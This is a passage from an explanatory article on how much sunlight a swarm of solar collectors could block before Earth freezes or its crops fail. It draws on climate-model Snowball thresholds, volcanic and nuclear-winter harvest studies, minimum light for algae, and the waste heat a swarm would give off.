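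After the freeze, the air near the surface averaged about −33 °C in the tropics and −73 °C at the poles. Some 1,700 years later, the sea ice was nearly 150 metres thick and still growing. Much of the northern land still warmed above 0 °C in summer, partly because Obase and colleagues had replaced its vegetation with dark bare soil in their simulation.

### Why the models disagree

Obase and colleagues report that in earlier three-dimensional models with modern geography, including the American models that Jun Yang's team used in 2012, Earth froze over when sunlight dimmed by 8 to 10.5%. In those earlier models, the final freeze began once sea ice covered 55 to 76% of the ocean, compared with about 40% in the Japanese model.

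The most likely reason is the brightness of snow. Cold snow in the Japanese model reflects up to 85% of visible light, which strengthens the runaway cooling. This may not be the whole explanation, because some of the earlier models used values almost as high. The Japanese model also does not account for snow darkening as it ages or thin ice letting light through. Obase and colleagues say these omissions might exaggerate the feedback.

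Clouds also differ between models. In the Hamburg model they have almost no net effect above sea ice, but in an American model called FOAM they trap about 30 watts per square metre there, enough to slow the ice's spread considerably. FOAM also leaves out the movement of sea ice. Wind and currents carry real sea ice towards the equator, where it cools the water and reflects more sunlight.

These differences affect whether some ocean might stay open. In several models the ice stops in the tropics and leaves a strip of open water around the equator, which could shelter marine life. FOAM remains stable with ice over 65% of the ocean, while the Hamburg model has no stable climate with more than 56.6% of the ocean covered. It would be unwise to count on such a strip. Feulner and colleagues note that stable strips often appear in models without moving ice, and that they also depend on how a model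 handles clouds.

Continents reflect more light than open ocean and put less water vapour into the air, so a planet with land freezes more easily than one without. Feulner and colleagues simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean, with pre-industrial carbon dioxide, and it froze when sunlight fell by about 8%. Taken alone, this result suggests that Earth's threshold is somewhat below 8%, although their model simplifies the atmosphere considerably.

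The amount of dimming needed to freeze Earth also depends on what covers the land. In the simple model in *Interaction between vegetation and Snowball phases in the late Proterozoic Earth* (2026), a planet with continents of bare granite freezes when sunlight dims by 5%, with carbon dioxide anywhere from 100 to 400 parts per million (ppm). The result is the same whether the continents are arranged as they are today or as they were over 700 million years ago. Pale rock reflects more light than forest does, so if cold or darkness killed much of the world's vegetation, Earth might freeze with less dimming than models with living forests indicate.

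These experiments omit two other processes that would make freezing easier. Ice sheets could spread over land, and a colder ocean would absorb carbon dioxide. Obase and colleagues cite studies in which this absorption lowers the atmospheric level by 50 to 150 ppm. However, the air now contains about 50% more carbon dioxide than it did before industrialization, which should allow about one more percentage point of dimming before Earth freezes, as calculated from the 1.7% rule. The threshold remains uncertain, but a dimming of 5% held for many centuries could not be considered safe, and one above 10% would probably freeze the planet.

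### If the sunlight came back

Collectors can move, so it matters whether the ice would retreat once they stopped blocking sunlight. Voigt and Marotzke tested this by restoring sunlight at different stages of a freeze. In one run, the oceans were two years from freezing over completely. Ice covered 87.7% of them, leaving only a narrow band of open water in the equatorial Pacific. The ice melted rapidly once full sunlight returned.

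In another run with the same ice cover, the ocean was 0.4 °C colder and the ice half a metre thicker, and the last open water froze within two years even though full sunlight had returned. Restoring full sunlight a year earlier, at 81.7% ice cover, kept that ocean from freezing over. If normal sunlight is fully restored, the point of no return in this model is therefore somewhere above 80% ice cover.

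Restoring only part of the sunlight is much less effective. Voigt and Marotzke started from a 9% dimming and reduced it to 6%, which had not frozen the oceans within 1,000 years when applied to today's climate. When ice covered 34% of the ocean, it retreated after this change. When ice covered 57%, it held steady for about 300 years while the water below kept cooling, and the oceans froze over after 393 years. When the dimming was reduced only to 7%, they froze over in 52 years. Builders who had dimmed Earth too much would therefore have to restore more sunlight than they would have needed to leave in the first place.

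Once ice covers every ocean, normal sunlight is not enough to melt it. In *Interaction between vegetation and Snowball phases in the late Proterozoic Earth*, the oceans stayed frozen at today's sunlight with either arrangement of continents. Geologists think Earth escaped its ancient Snowball episodes because volcanoes kept adding carbon dioxide to the air over millions of years. Simulations differ widely on how much carbon dioxide a thaw would require. In the Hamburg model, the ice broke up under normal sunlight with 100 times today's carbon dioxide, but not with ten times. In other simulations, a frozen Earth is still nearly 30 °C too cold to thaw with several hundred times today's level.

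### What happens at smaller dimmings

Earth would become much harsher long before it froze. The rule of 1.8 °C of cooling for each 1% of sunlight lost applies once the ocean has adjusted, which takes centuries, but much of the cooling on land and in surface water would happen within the first decades.

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 briefly tested how Earth responds to lost sunlight. It left a haze of sulphur droplets in the stratosphere. At its thickest, the haze cut the energy Earth absorbed by roughly 3 watts per square metre, as much as if the Sun had dimmed by a little over 1%. The following year was about 0.5 °C cooler worldwide. A permanent loss of that size would cool Earth by about 2 °C, but most of the haze cleared within two or three years, before the ocean could respond fully. Wars and asteroid impacts could create far thicker hazes, which would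 do most of their damage through failed harvests.

The best evidence on lasting dimming comes from experiments designed for climate policy. In the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), research groups run the same experiments on many climate models. The first experiment, G1, quadruples carbon dioxide and dims the Sun just enough to cancel the warming. The dimming required averaged about 4% across a dozen models. That is 2% for each doubling of carbon dioxide, so a 1% dimming would cool Earth by about 1.5 °C, slightly less than the 1.7% rule implies (arithmetic).

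The average temperature in G1 did not change, but the tropics ended up about 0.3 °C cooler than before and the poles about 0.8 °C warmer. Carbon dioxide traps heat day and night at every latitude, while a weaker Sun mostly affects the places that get the most light. Worldwide rainfall fell by about 4.5%, because sunlight supplies most of the energy that evaporates water from the sea. Extra carbon dioxide does not replace that energy at the sea surface, since much of its warming effect is on the air. A newer generation of models gave much the same results. In a later GeoMIP experiment, G6solar, the Sun weakens gradually over this century so that a world with high emissions warms only as much as one with medium emissions.

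Collectors would dim the Sun without adding carbon dioxide, so the cooling would also reduce rainfall. In models, worldwide rainfall typically falls by 2 to 3% for each degree of cooling when the Sun weakens. The cooling and rainfall figures in the table are changes from the climate before the dimming. They are extrapolated from these rules by arithmetic and become less reliable towards the bottom.

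| Dimming | Eventual cooling | Loss of rainfall | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5–1.8 °C | About 4% | Sea ice and glaciers recover much of what they have lost to recent warming |
| 2% | 3–3.5 °C | About 8% | Sea ice, glaciers and winter snow spread well beyond their pre-industrial limits |
| 4% | 6–7 °C | About 15% | Sea ice covers 20% of the ocean in the Japanese model |
| 6% | 9–11 °C or more | Over 20% | Sea ice reaches latitude 40° in the Hamburg model, and the Japanese model freezes |

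A dimming of 1.1% might look welcome, because it would offset the 2.7 watts per square metre of heating that Balbi and Lingam attribute to the greenhouse gases people have added. The average temperature would return to roughly its pre-industrial level, though with less rain. A 4% dimming would be far more serious, because the last ice age was only about 6 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate. Ice sheets might take thousands of years to grow over Canada and Scandinavia again, but farmers there would feel the cold almost at once. In Obase and colleagues' simulation of a 4% dimming, snow lay all year on more of the land, and the current that carries warm water into the North Atlantic weakened substantially.

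The figure for a 6% loss of sunlight can be checked against the Hamburg model. After 1,000 years, the model's air had lost 55% of its water vapour. Air holds about 7% less vapour for each degree it cools, so this implies a cooling of about 11 °C, which is at the top of the range in the table. Ice extending to latitude 40° would reach New York and the coast of Portugal.

### Could greenhouse gases make up for the lost sunlight?

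People, or the builders, could in principle keep Earth warm by adding greenhouse gases. The best evidence for this is Earth's history. The Sun was 20 to 25% fainter between about 4 and 2.5 billion years ago, yet rocks from that time show that Earth had liquid water. Researchers still debate why, but a stronger greenhouse effect is a leading explanation.

Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming as the one before. If a doubling offsets 1.7 to 2% of dimming, the amount needed to keep Earth at its pre-industrial temperature grows exponentially with the dimming. Avoiding a Snowball takes much less carbon dioxide. Feulner and colleagues searched for the minimum on a simulated ocean-covered planet by lowering carbon dioxide step by step at each level of sunlight until the oceans froze.

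| Dimming | CO₂ that just prevents a Snowball on an ocean planet | CO₂ that keeps the pre-industrial temperature (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 100 ppm | 2,000–2,700 ppm |
| 8.4% | 380 ppm | 5,100–8,600 ppm |
| 11.6% | About 1,160 ppm | 16,000–32,000 ppm |
| 17.3% | 9,900 ppm | Over 100,000 ppm |

The smaller figures would not ensure a liveable planet. Just before it freezes over, the ocean world can have an average surface temperature of about −15 °C, nearly 30 °C below Earth's today. Real continents would also raise the minimum sunlight needed to keep the planet from freezing over.

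Greenhouse gases could offset a dimming of 1 or 2%, and emissions already in the air would offset the first 1.1%. Offsetting 8% would have serious side effects, because everyone on Earth would constantly breathe carbon dioxide at concentrations near or above the U.S. workplace limit of 5,000 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day. Some people become drowsy at 10,000 ppm. Offsetting 17% would make the air dangerous to breathe, and the rule that each doubling of carbon dioxide causes equal warming is no longer reliable at such concentrations.

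The amount of carbon dioxide needed is also a problem. One ppm in the atmosphere weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so raising the level from about 430 to 5,100 ppm would take 36,000 billion tonnes. Even if the ocean absorbed none of it, that is about 900 years of emissions at today's rate of around 40 billion tonnes a year. An advanced industry could probably work faster, or use fluorine compounds that trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne and are harmless to breathe at low concentrations. That could keep the temperature steady through a larger dimming, but rainfall would still decline and plants would still be short of light.

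Anyone who added carbon dioxide to offset the shade would also have to keep the two in balance. Most of the gas would stay in the air for centuries, but the collectors could move aside or fail within years. If enough carbon dioxide had been added to cancel an 8.4% dimming and the dimming then ended suddenly, Earth would be on course to warm by 13 to 15 °C (arithmetic).

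## How much sunlight can be lost before plants and food supplies fail?

Crops lose some yield with the first per cent of dimming. If Earth stayed warm, farmers could probably still feed everyone until dimming reached between 13% and 50%, and plants as a group would keep growing until about 99%, when most photosynthesis would stop. If Earth also cooled, the cold would ruin many harvests at much smaller losses of light.

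### How much light plants need

Plants grow on light with wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres (nm), roughly the range that people can see. Biologists call this light photosynthetically active radiation, and it carries a little under half of the energy in sunlight. They measure it in micromoles (µmol) of photons, the particles of light, per square metre per second. One micromole is 6 × 10¹⁷ photons. Full midday sun at the equator delivers about 2,000 µmol per square metre per second.

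A leaf in darkness loses carbon, because its cells keep burning sugar to stay alive. As the light gets brighter, photosynthesis replaces more of that sugar, and at the compensation point the leaf breaks even. Above this point, the leaf gains in proportion to the light until its enzymes cannot process carbon dioxide any faster. The leaf is then saturated, and extra light adds little. Biologists draw this relationship as a light response curve. Typical values, in µmol per square metre per second, are:

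| Plant | Compensation point | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat leaf | About 20 | About 1,000 |
| Maize leaf | About 20 | Not fully saturated at 2,000 |
| Forest-floor shade plant | 1–5 | 100–200 |
| Ocean phytoplankton (drifting microscopic algae) | 0.3–5 | 50–300 |

Even closely related species can respond very differently to light. *Unicellular versus Filamentous* compares two species of *Ancylonema*, a genus of algae that live on glaciers. The light-response curve of one begins to bend at 109 µmol and that of the other at 452 µmol.

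A simple equation describes the curve for a single leaf:

net gain = Pmax × (1 − e^(−α × I ÷ Pmax)) − R

I is the light, Pmax is the fastest rate at which the leaf can take up carbon dioxide, α is the uptake per photon in dim light, and R is the loss from respiration. Reasonable values for wheat are 30 for Pmax, 0.05 for α and 1 for R. Compared with its gain in full sun, the leaf then gains (arithmetic):

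- At 10% dimming: 98.5%
- At 50% dimming: 84%
- At 90% dimming: 27%
- At 99% dimming: nothing

A whole field is more sensitive than this. Its upper leaves shade the lower ones, and for much of the day the Sun is low or behind cloud, so most leaves are well below saturation. Greenhouse growers use a rule of thumb that 1% less light reduces the yield of most crops by 0.5 to 1%.

### Why infrared cannot replace visible light

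Plants could not grow on the infrared from a finished swarm, at wavelengths of around 10,000 nm, because photosynthesis depends on the energy of each photon as well as on the total. To split water, the first step in making sugar, a plant needs photons at least about as energetic as those of deep red light. A photon's energy in electronvolts (eV) is 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres (arithmetic):

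- Red light at 680 nm: 1,240 ÷ 680 = 1.8 eV
- Infrared at 10,000 nm: 1,240 ÷ 10,000 = 0.12 eV

Fifteen of these infrared photons carry as much energy as one red photon, but a leaf cannot combine their energy to make sugar. A molecule that absorbs one passes the energy on as heat within trillionths of a second, usually long before the next arrives, so the photons only warm the leaf.

Some microbes can use slightly longer wavelengths than plants. A few cyanobacteria grow on light of about 750 nm, and certain bacteria that do not release oxygen can use wavelengths a little over 1,000 nm. A swarm would glow at ten times that wavelength. Collectors at 400 kelvin would emit about one part in 10¹⁸ of their energy as light that plants can use (arithmetic).

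### The least light that can support growth

The lowest light level at which anyone has observed algae growing in nature was measured in the Arctic Ocean. In 2020, the research ship *Polarstern* drifted with the sea ice as the Sun returned after the polar night. In *Photosynthetic light requirement near the theoretical minimum detected in Arctic microalgae*, Hoppe, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) describe how they measured light down to 50 metres at three sites under the ice and took daily water samples to measure chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae.

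Chlorophyll stayed at 0.01 to 0.02 micrograms per litre until mid-March, then rose to 0.05 by mid-April. By a cautious estimate, growth had begun by 28 March, when the water received a daily average of no more than 0.04 ± 0.02 µmol of photons. Earlier studies had put the minimum light for algal growth at least about ten times higher. Biochemists calculate that photosynthesis cannot support growth below about 0.01 µmol, which leaves algae little room to evolve a lower light requirement.

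Hoppe and colleagues point out that the algae started growing only when the light returned, although stored food and organic matter in the water had been available all winter. This suggests that the growth depended on light rather than on those other sources. They also added 33% to every light reading in case brighter patches lay under thin snow, so their figures are more likely to overstate the light than understate it.

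The minimum of 0.04 µmol is a 50,000th of full midday sun. The sea surface receives about 400 µmol averaged over day and night, all seasons and all latitudes, so dimming sunlight evenly by 99.99% would reduce the average to that minimum. Moonlight would not be enough. *Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), puts full moonlight at about a millionth of normal daylight, or 0.002 µmol, which is a fifth of the theoretical minimum of 0.01 µmol.

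Algae growing this close to the limit would not sustain the ocean's fish. Once the Arctic algae began to grow, their biomass increased by roughly 6% a day, with a large margin of error, and the light was steadily getting brighter. They also live in near-freezing water, where cells burn little sugar. Many plants can survive for a while in much less light than they need to grow. In *Photophysiologically active green, red, and brown macroalgae living in the Arctic*, Summers, Fragoso and Johnsen (2023) found that seaweeds collected during the polar night in January looked healthier than those from October and had longer blades with new tissue. Kelp can grow in the dark by using food it stored in summer, but it needs another summer to replace that food.

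### What volcanic haze did to harvests

The haze from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled Earth and reduced the sunlight reaching crops. In *Estimating global agricultural effects of geoengineering using volcanic eruptions* (2018), Proctor, Hsiang and colleagues used this haze to separate the effect of lost light on crops from that of cooling. Readings from 859 ground stations showed that the haze had cut direct sunlight by 21% but raised scattered light by 20%, for a total loss of 2.5%.

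They then compared each country's harvests in hazy years with its harvests in clear ones, using statistics to remove the effects of temperature, rain, cloud and El Niño. The change in sunlight alone cut maize yields by 9.3%, and yields of soy, rice and wheat by 4.8%. Maize probably suffered more because its leaves can use brighter light. Soy, rice and wheat also gain more from scattered light, which reaches leaves in the shade.

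These are surprisingly large losses for 2.5% less light. They imply that each 1% of dimming reduces the soy, rice and wheat harvest by 1.9% and the maize harvest by 3.7%, several times what the greenhouse rule predicts. Proctor and colleagues note that volcanic haze damages the ozone layer, so stronger ultraviolet light may have caused some of the losses. The haze from El Chichón, which erupted in Mexico in 1982, did less harm relative to its thickness, and they could not tell whether this was because its particles were different or because the measurements were worse.

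Collectors would not affect the ozone layer, which would make them less harmful than haze. But they would reduce direct and scattered light equally, so shaded leaves would not get the extra scattered light they receive under haze. For a 1% dimming, a reasonable range for the loss from reduced light alone is 0.5 to 4%.

Cooling could cancel that loss while the world is warmer than is best for its crops. Proctor and colleagues used their results to project the effects of a haze like Pinatubo's, maintained by aircraft or balloons to slow global warming. By the 2050s and 2060s, the haze cools farmland by 0.88 °C, which raises maize yields by 6.3%, but the dimmer light lowers them by 5.3%. They found no clear net effect on any of the four crops. A dimming of about 1% by collectors might therefore leave total harvests about the same, although farmers in cold countries would probably lose and some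 in hot countries would gain.

### What nuclear winter adds

For larger losses of light, the best evidence comes from research on nuclear war. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and the soot could then block sunlight around the world for years. Simulations published in 2022 combine models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate what people would have left to eat. Their smallest and largest cases are:

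| | Small war between India and Pakistan | War between the United States, its allies and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Soot in the stratosphere | 5 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
| Greatest loss of sunlight on cropland | About 6% | About 75% |
| Greatest cooling on cropland | 1.5 °C | 14.8 °C |
| Loss of calories from main crops | 7% on average over five years | About 90% after three to four years |
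| Loss of plant growth in the ocean | 3% | 37% |
| People without food after two years | 255 million | 5.3 billion |

The sunlight percentages are calculated from losses of 10 and 130 watts per square metre. The number of people without food is based on the assumptions that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. Even the 7% fall in crop calories would be larger than any since records began in 1961.

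Nobody has run these simulations with darkness and cold separated, but the location of the losses helps distinguish their effects. With 27 million tonnes of soot, crop calories fall by more than half across the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, but by less than 10% in India, Pakistan and Israel. The soot spreads worldwide, so these three countries also lose a good deal of light. Cold must therefore cause most of the losses at this level, by slowing crops so much that they do not ripen in time. Australian wheat holds up even in the largest case, because the simulated temperatures there suit it better.

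Researchers disagree about how much soot a war would produce. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, contrasts an estimate of over 5 billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot to form and spread. This disagreement has little bearing on collectors, whose effect on food depends on how crops respond to a given loss of light and warmth. The evidence on crop responses is limited because the 2022 results depend on a single crop model. In the 5-million-tonne case, six other crop models predict larger losses on average.

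A lasting loss of sunlight would cool Earth far more than an equal loss during a nuclear winter, so it would do far more harm to farming. Soot that, at its peak, blocks 6% of the sunlight reaching cropland cools that land by only 1.5 °C before the sky clears, while a lasting dimming of 6% would eventually cool Earth by 9 °C or more.

The simulations also show roughly how large a harvest loss people could survive. After a 50% fall in crop calories, there would still be enough food for everyone, but only if people ate all the grain that now goes to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally across the world. If Earth stayed warm, lost light alone would cut harvests in half at (arithmetic):

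- 50% dimming, if each 1% of light costs 1% of yield
- 26% dimming, at the rate Proctor and colleagues found for soy, rice and wheat
- 13% dimming, at the rate they found for maize

The lowest estimate extrapolates far beyond the 2.5% dimming it is based on. Plants' response to light levels off in bright light, which makes the higher estimates more plausible. In practice, famine would start with much less dimming, because people do not share food equally now.

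### The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs

Earth went almost completely dark about 66 million years ago, when debris from an asteroid impact filled the sky. The asteroid was some 10 km wide and hit what is now Mexico, and 75% of species died out, according to CNN (2023). Several teams have simulated how dark it became.

In the simulation NCAR describes, fires around the world released 15 billion tonnes of soot, a hundred times as much as in the largest nuclear case. Light at the surface stayed below 1% of normal for almost two years. Land cooled by as much as 28 °C and the oceans by as much as 11 °C. A wheat leaf makes no net gain from photosynthesis at 1% of normal light, so this level is a reasonable threshold for the end of most photosynthesis.

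Clay Tabor's team simulated soot, sulphur and dust to find which did the most harm. *Darkness, not cold, likely responsible for dinosaur-killing extinction* (2020), a release from the American Geophysical Union, reports that soot held photosynthesis below 1% of normal for well over a year. Sulphur blocked less light, and dust fell out of the air sooner. The team considered darkness a bigger cause of the extinction than cold, partly because the sea near the poles cooled little more than it does in an ordinary winter.

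Cem Berk Senel's team found a similar length of darkness but attributed it to dust instead. They measured dust grains at Tanis, a site in North Dakota where the impact left about a metre of debris, compared with only centimetres at most sites. *Fine silicate dust from Chicxulub crater excavation shuts down photosynthesis* (Claeys, Senel and colleagues, 2024) reports that grains of 0.8 to 8 thousandths of a millimetre could stay in the air for about 15 years, cool the surface by up to 15 °C and stop photosynthesis for nearly 1.7 years. In their simulations, soot and sulphur could not do this without the dust. In Physics Today's *The dust that may have killed the dinosaurs* (2023), Tabor said that this contrasts with earlier studies that blamed soot.

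Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016) dispute that the world went dark. In *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, they argue that soot left enough light for plants and that cold at high latitudes and drought elsewhere explain which species died. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* follows their method, simulating 20 to 2,600 million tonnes of soot. The largest amount cools the planet by 8 to 11 °C and cuts rainfall on land by 75 to 85%. NCAR's simulation has nearly six times that much soot, so much of the disagreement comes from the amount of soot assumed.

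The pattern of survival is consistent with a long interruption to the food supply, but it does not prove that darkness caused it. Land plants could regrow from dormant seeds. ScienceAlert reports that animals with flexible diets and habitats were more likely to survive. Animals that ate seeds, insects or dead matter did not depend on fresh leaves. Tabor's team suggests that polar coasts were refuges because life there was already used to cold and long darkness.

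The survival of algae in the sea is harder to explain. The palaeontologist Jan Smit objected in the Deccan Herald that Senel's account does not show how marine plants survived. Many algae may have survived as resting cysts, which can last for years. Hoppe and colleagues also found that Arctic algae keep their photosynthetic machinery working through the polar night and can use light as soon as it returns. But a polar night lasts months, and 620 days without photosynthesis would be much harder to survive.

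After the impact, enough light for plants to recover returned within about four years. A swarm of collectors might block that light permanently, and seeds and cysts can survive for a long time without it, but not indefinitely.

### Could people eat without sunlight?

If plants failed, the danger to people would be hunger, not a lack of oxygen. The air holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen, enough for 8 billion people to breathe for several hundred thousand years. Even if every plant and all the organic matter in the soil rotted away, less than 1% of that oxygen would be used up (arithmetic).

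The world's grain stores hold around 900 million tonnes. Eight billion people eating only grain, at 2,100 kilocalories each a day, would need about 1,760 million tonnes a year, so the stores would last about six months if shared perfectly, and less if the light failed just before a harvest. Slaughtering livestock would add some food, but once the grass died, farmers would have to kill the animals quickly and freeze the meat.

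In 2014 the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce published *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a book on how to produce food after a disaster that blocks the Sun. Denkenberger later helped found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies what it calls resilient foods. Some of these still need a little light. Seaweed grows in dimmer and colder conditions than most crops, and hardy crops could replace those that are sensitive to cold. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for mixes of frost-resistant crops that could feed New Zealand through a nuclear winter with no foreign trade. Seaweed and hardy crops would help if sunlight were partly blocked, but not in permanent darkness.

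Other resilient foods come from plants that have already grown. Mushrooms can grow on wood, factories can turn wood into sugar, and people can press an edible concentrate from leaves. If a tenth of the energy in the world's existing plant matter ended up as food, it would feed everyone for about 60 years. This calculation ignores rot and the difficulty of cutting down every forest. Some of these foods have not been shown to be safe, and *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* describes a search for toxins in concentrate made from red maple leaves.

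Bacteria that feed on natural gas could also supply protein, and companies already use them to make animal feed. Two kilograms of gas yield about one kilogram of dried bacteria. Feeding everyone this way would take nearly 3 billion tonnes of gas a year, about as much as the world now extracts (arithmetic). People could not live on bacteria alone, so this figure only shows the scale.

In permanent darkness, food would eventually have to come from some other source of energy, such as nuclear power or the collectors themselves. Electricity can split water into hydrogen, and some bacteria grow on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. The Finnish company Solar Foods already makes protein powder in this way. Another method is to grow crops under lamps, which wastes far more energy. Suppose that 20% of the electricity becomes food energy with bacteria and 1.5% with crops under lamps (arithmetic):

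- Food for one person: 2,100 kilocalories a day, or about 100 watts
- Food for 8 billion people: 0.8 terawatts
- Electricity needed with bacteria: 0.8 ÷ 0.20 = 4 terawatts
- Electricity needed with lamps: 0.8 ÷ 0.015 = 53 terawatts

The world now generates about 3.6 terawatts of electricity on average. Growing enough bacteria to feed everyone would take slightly more than that, and growing everyone's food under lamps would take almost three times the total energy people used in 2019. An industry that captured 1% of the Sun's output could grow the bacteria with about a trillionth of its supply, so energy would be the hard limit only if people had to provide it themselves.

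It is much less certain that anyone could build the factories in time. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* plans balanced diets for the 150-million-tonne nuclear winter, but lists serious doubts about its assumptions. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, so the plan depends on climate models. It also depends on how well industry, energy supplies and trade keep working, and the COVID-19 pandemic showed how easily a smaller shock disrupts them. Bad government policies might make the situation worse.

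Collectors would improve these odds in some ways, because they would not destroy cities or factories as a war would, and a slow dimming might give people years to prepare. But they would also worsen the odds, because most plans for resilient foods only need to cover about ten years, and food production without sunlight would have to continue for as long as the collectors stayed in place.

### What fails first at each level of dimming

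The table distinguishes between a dimmed Earth that cools and one kept warm by something else. The crop loss figures are for lasting dimming and are extrapolated from the greenhouse rule and the Pinatubo results.

| Dimming | First failure if Earth cools | First failure if Earth stays warm | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None, as cooling may offset the lost light | None, but yields fall by 0.5–4% | Fairly good, from harvests after Pinatubo |
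| 3% | Grain farming near its cold limit, as in Canada and Russia | Food supplies of the poorest, as yields fall by 1.5–11% | Fair for cooling, weaker for light |
| 6% | Most grain farming outside the tropics, with a risk that the oceans later freeze over | Food supplies of poor importing countries, as yields fall by 3–22% | Good for severe cooling, but the effect on farming is inferred |
| 15% | Nearly all outdoor farming, long before the oceans freeze over | Enough food for everyone, in the worst case | Good for freezing, weak for light alone |
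| 50% | Nearly all outdoor farming within a few years | Enough food for everyone, even by the milder greenhouse estimate of 1% of yield for each 1% of light | Weak, as no one has tested crops worldwide at this level |
| 75% | Harvests almost everywhere within a year or two | Most harvests | Fair for cold and dark together, from one crop model |
| 99% | Most photosynthesis, at once | Most photosynthesis, at once | Good for plants, but scientists dispute its role in the dinosaurs' extinction |
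| 99.99% | Growth of the hardiest known algae | Growth of the hardiest known algae | Fair, from one field study close to the theoretical limit |
| 100% | All photosynthesis that depends on the Sun | All photosynthesis that depends on the Sun | Certain, from basic physics |

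## Would the heat given off by the collectors keep Earth warm?

The heat could keep Earth warm if the collectors surrounded the Sun evenly inside Earth's orbit and used the power where they collected it. Once complete, such a swarm would leave Earth in permanent night at an average of roughly 5 °C, about 10 °C colder than now. Collectors at L1 would return almost no heat to Earth, while a complete swarm just beyond Earth's orbit would return enough to boil the oceans away. If Earth received neither light nor heat, ice would cover the oceans within about 15 years.

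### Why collectors must give off what they absorb

A swarm at a steady temperature radiates as much power as it takes in, and storing the energy could not prevent this for long. Wright explains in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that a swarm that kept storing energy would soon hold enough to break its own chemical bonds and escape the star's gravity. A rough calculation shows how soon. Suppose a swarm with the mass of Mercury, 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, took in all the Sun's output and could store 10 million joules per kilogram, about as much as good rocket fuel. It would be full after 2.4 hours. After 11 days, it would have collected enough energy for all its parts to escape the solar system.

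Astronomers who search for Dyson swarms write the energy budget as:

α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the starlight the collectors absorb, ε is energy from any other source, γ is waste heat, and ν is energy that leaves in any other form. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) introduces this budget for a civilisation in a steady state and ignores storage. The latest paper in the series, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026), generally treats ε and ν as negligible, so the waste heat equals the absorbed starlight.

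Reusing the energy would not change this. A second layer of machines could run on the waste heat of the first, and a third on the waste heat of the second, but the last layer would still have to radiate the same total power, though at a lower temperature.

### How warm a finished inner swarm would keep Earth

Suppose that a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiates its waste heat evenly in all outward directions. The same power that now crosses Earth's orbit as sunlight then crosses it as infrared. If Earth absorbs all the infrared that reaches it (arithmetic):

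- Power on each square metre facing the swarm: 1,361 W
- Average over Earth's whole surface: 1,361 ÷ 4 = 340 W/m²
- Temperature at which Earth radiates that much: (340 ÷ 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^¼ = 278 kelvin, or 5 °C

The true figure would be higher because the swarm would look much larger than the Sun. A swarm at Mercury's distance would appear about 46° wide in Earth's sky. Its heat would reach Earth from many angles, and a round planet intercepts rays equally well from any direction. For flat radiators that face away from the Sun, this multiplies the power Earth receives by 2 ÷ (1 + √(1 − r²)), where r is the swarm's distance from the Sun in AU. The increase is 4% at Mercury's distance and 18% at Venus's, and it approaches 100% just inside Earth's orbit.

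Earth now absorbs only about 238 of the 340 watts per square metre of sunlight it receives, because clouds, ice and land reflect the rest. They reflect very little infrared at the wavelengths the collectors emit. Earth would therefore absorb more energy from the swarm than it now does from the Sun, yet its surface would be colder.

Sunlight and infrared from a swarm would warm Earth differently because they would be absorbed in different places. Most sunlight that Earth absorbs passes through the air and heats the ground and sea. That heat escapes through water vapour and carbon dioxide, which absorb infrared and send part of it back down, so the surface must be warmer than the air above it. The same gases would absorb most of the swarm's infrared before it reached the ground, much of it high up, and some would go straight back to space. The greenhouse effect would be much weaker because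 the gases would block incoming heat about as well as outgoing heat.

A simple model with a single layer of air puts a number on this. The layer lets sunlight through and absorbs the same share of infrared in both directions. Earth's surface now radiates about 390 watts per square metre, and with a fraction f of the sunlight replaced by infrared, the model gives (arithmetic):

heat radiated by the surface = (1 − f) × 390 + f × 340

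- 9% coverage: 385.5 W/m², a cooling of 0.8 °C
- 50% coverage: 365 W/m², a cooling of about 5 °C
- 100% coverage: 340 W/m², a cooling of about 10 °C

The infrared therefore makes up for almost nine-tenths of the lost warmth. Without it, a 9% dimming would cool the surface by nearly 7 °C before any feedbacks, and would eventually freeze the oceans in both Voigt and Marotzke's model and Obase and colleagues' model. With it, the cooling before feedbacks would be 0.8 °C. The feedbacks described earlier would increase that to roughly 2 °C, so an evenly spread inner swarm might never take Earth past the Snowball threshold.

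As the swarm filled up, it would also remove the main cause of the runaway freeze, which is the reflection of sunlight by spreading ice. Fresh snow reflects most visible light but absorbs nearly all infrared at wavelengths of several microns. If only the swarm heated Earth, spreading ice would hardly change how much heat the planet absorbed.

### What only a climate model could settle

Treating the atmosphere as a single layer leaves out most of the weather. Roughly a third of the swarm's heat would arrive at wavelengths that clear, dry air lets through (arithmetic). Humid air and clouds would stop much of this heat, so some places on the surface would receive more than others. The infrared that the collectors emit depends on their temperature. If they radiate only outwards, they would be at about 630 kelvin at Mercury's distance from the Sun and about 390 kelvin just inside Earth's orbit.

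Temperatures would also differ greatly between latitudes, even with an average of 5 °C. If no heat moved between latitudes, the yearly average would be about 20 °C at the equator and −38 °C at the poles (arithmetic). Winds and ocean currents would reduce this contrast, but it is hard to predict by how much. Today the ground heats the air from below, which makes it rise, form clouds and drop rain. Air heated from above is more stable. Evaporation and rain would probably decrease, and the ocean might circulate quite differently.

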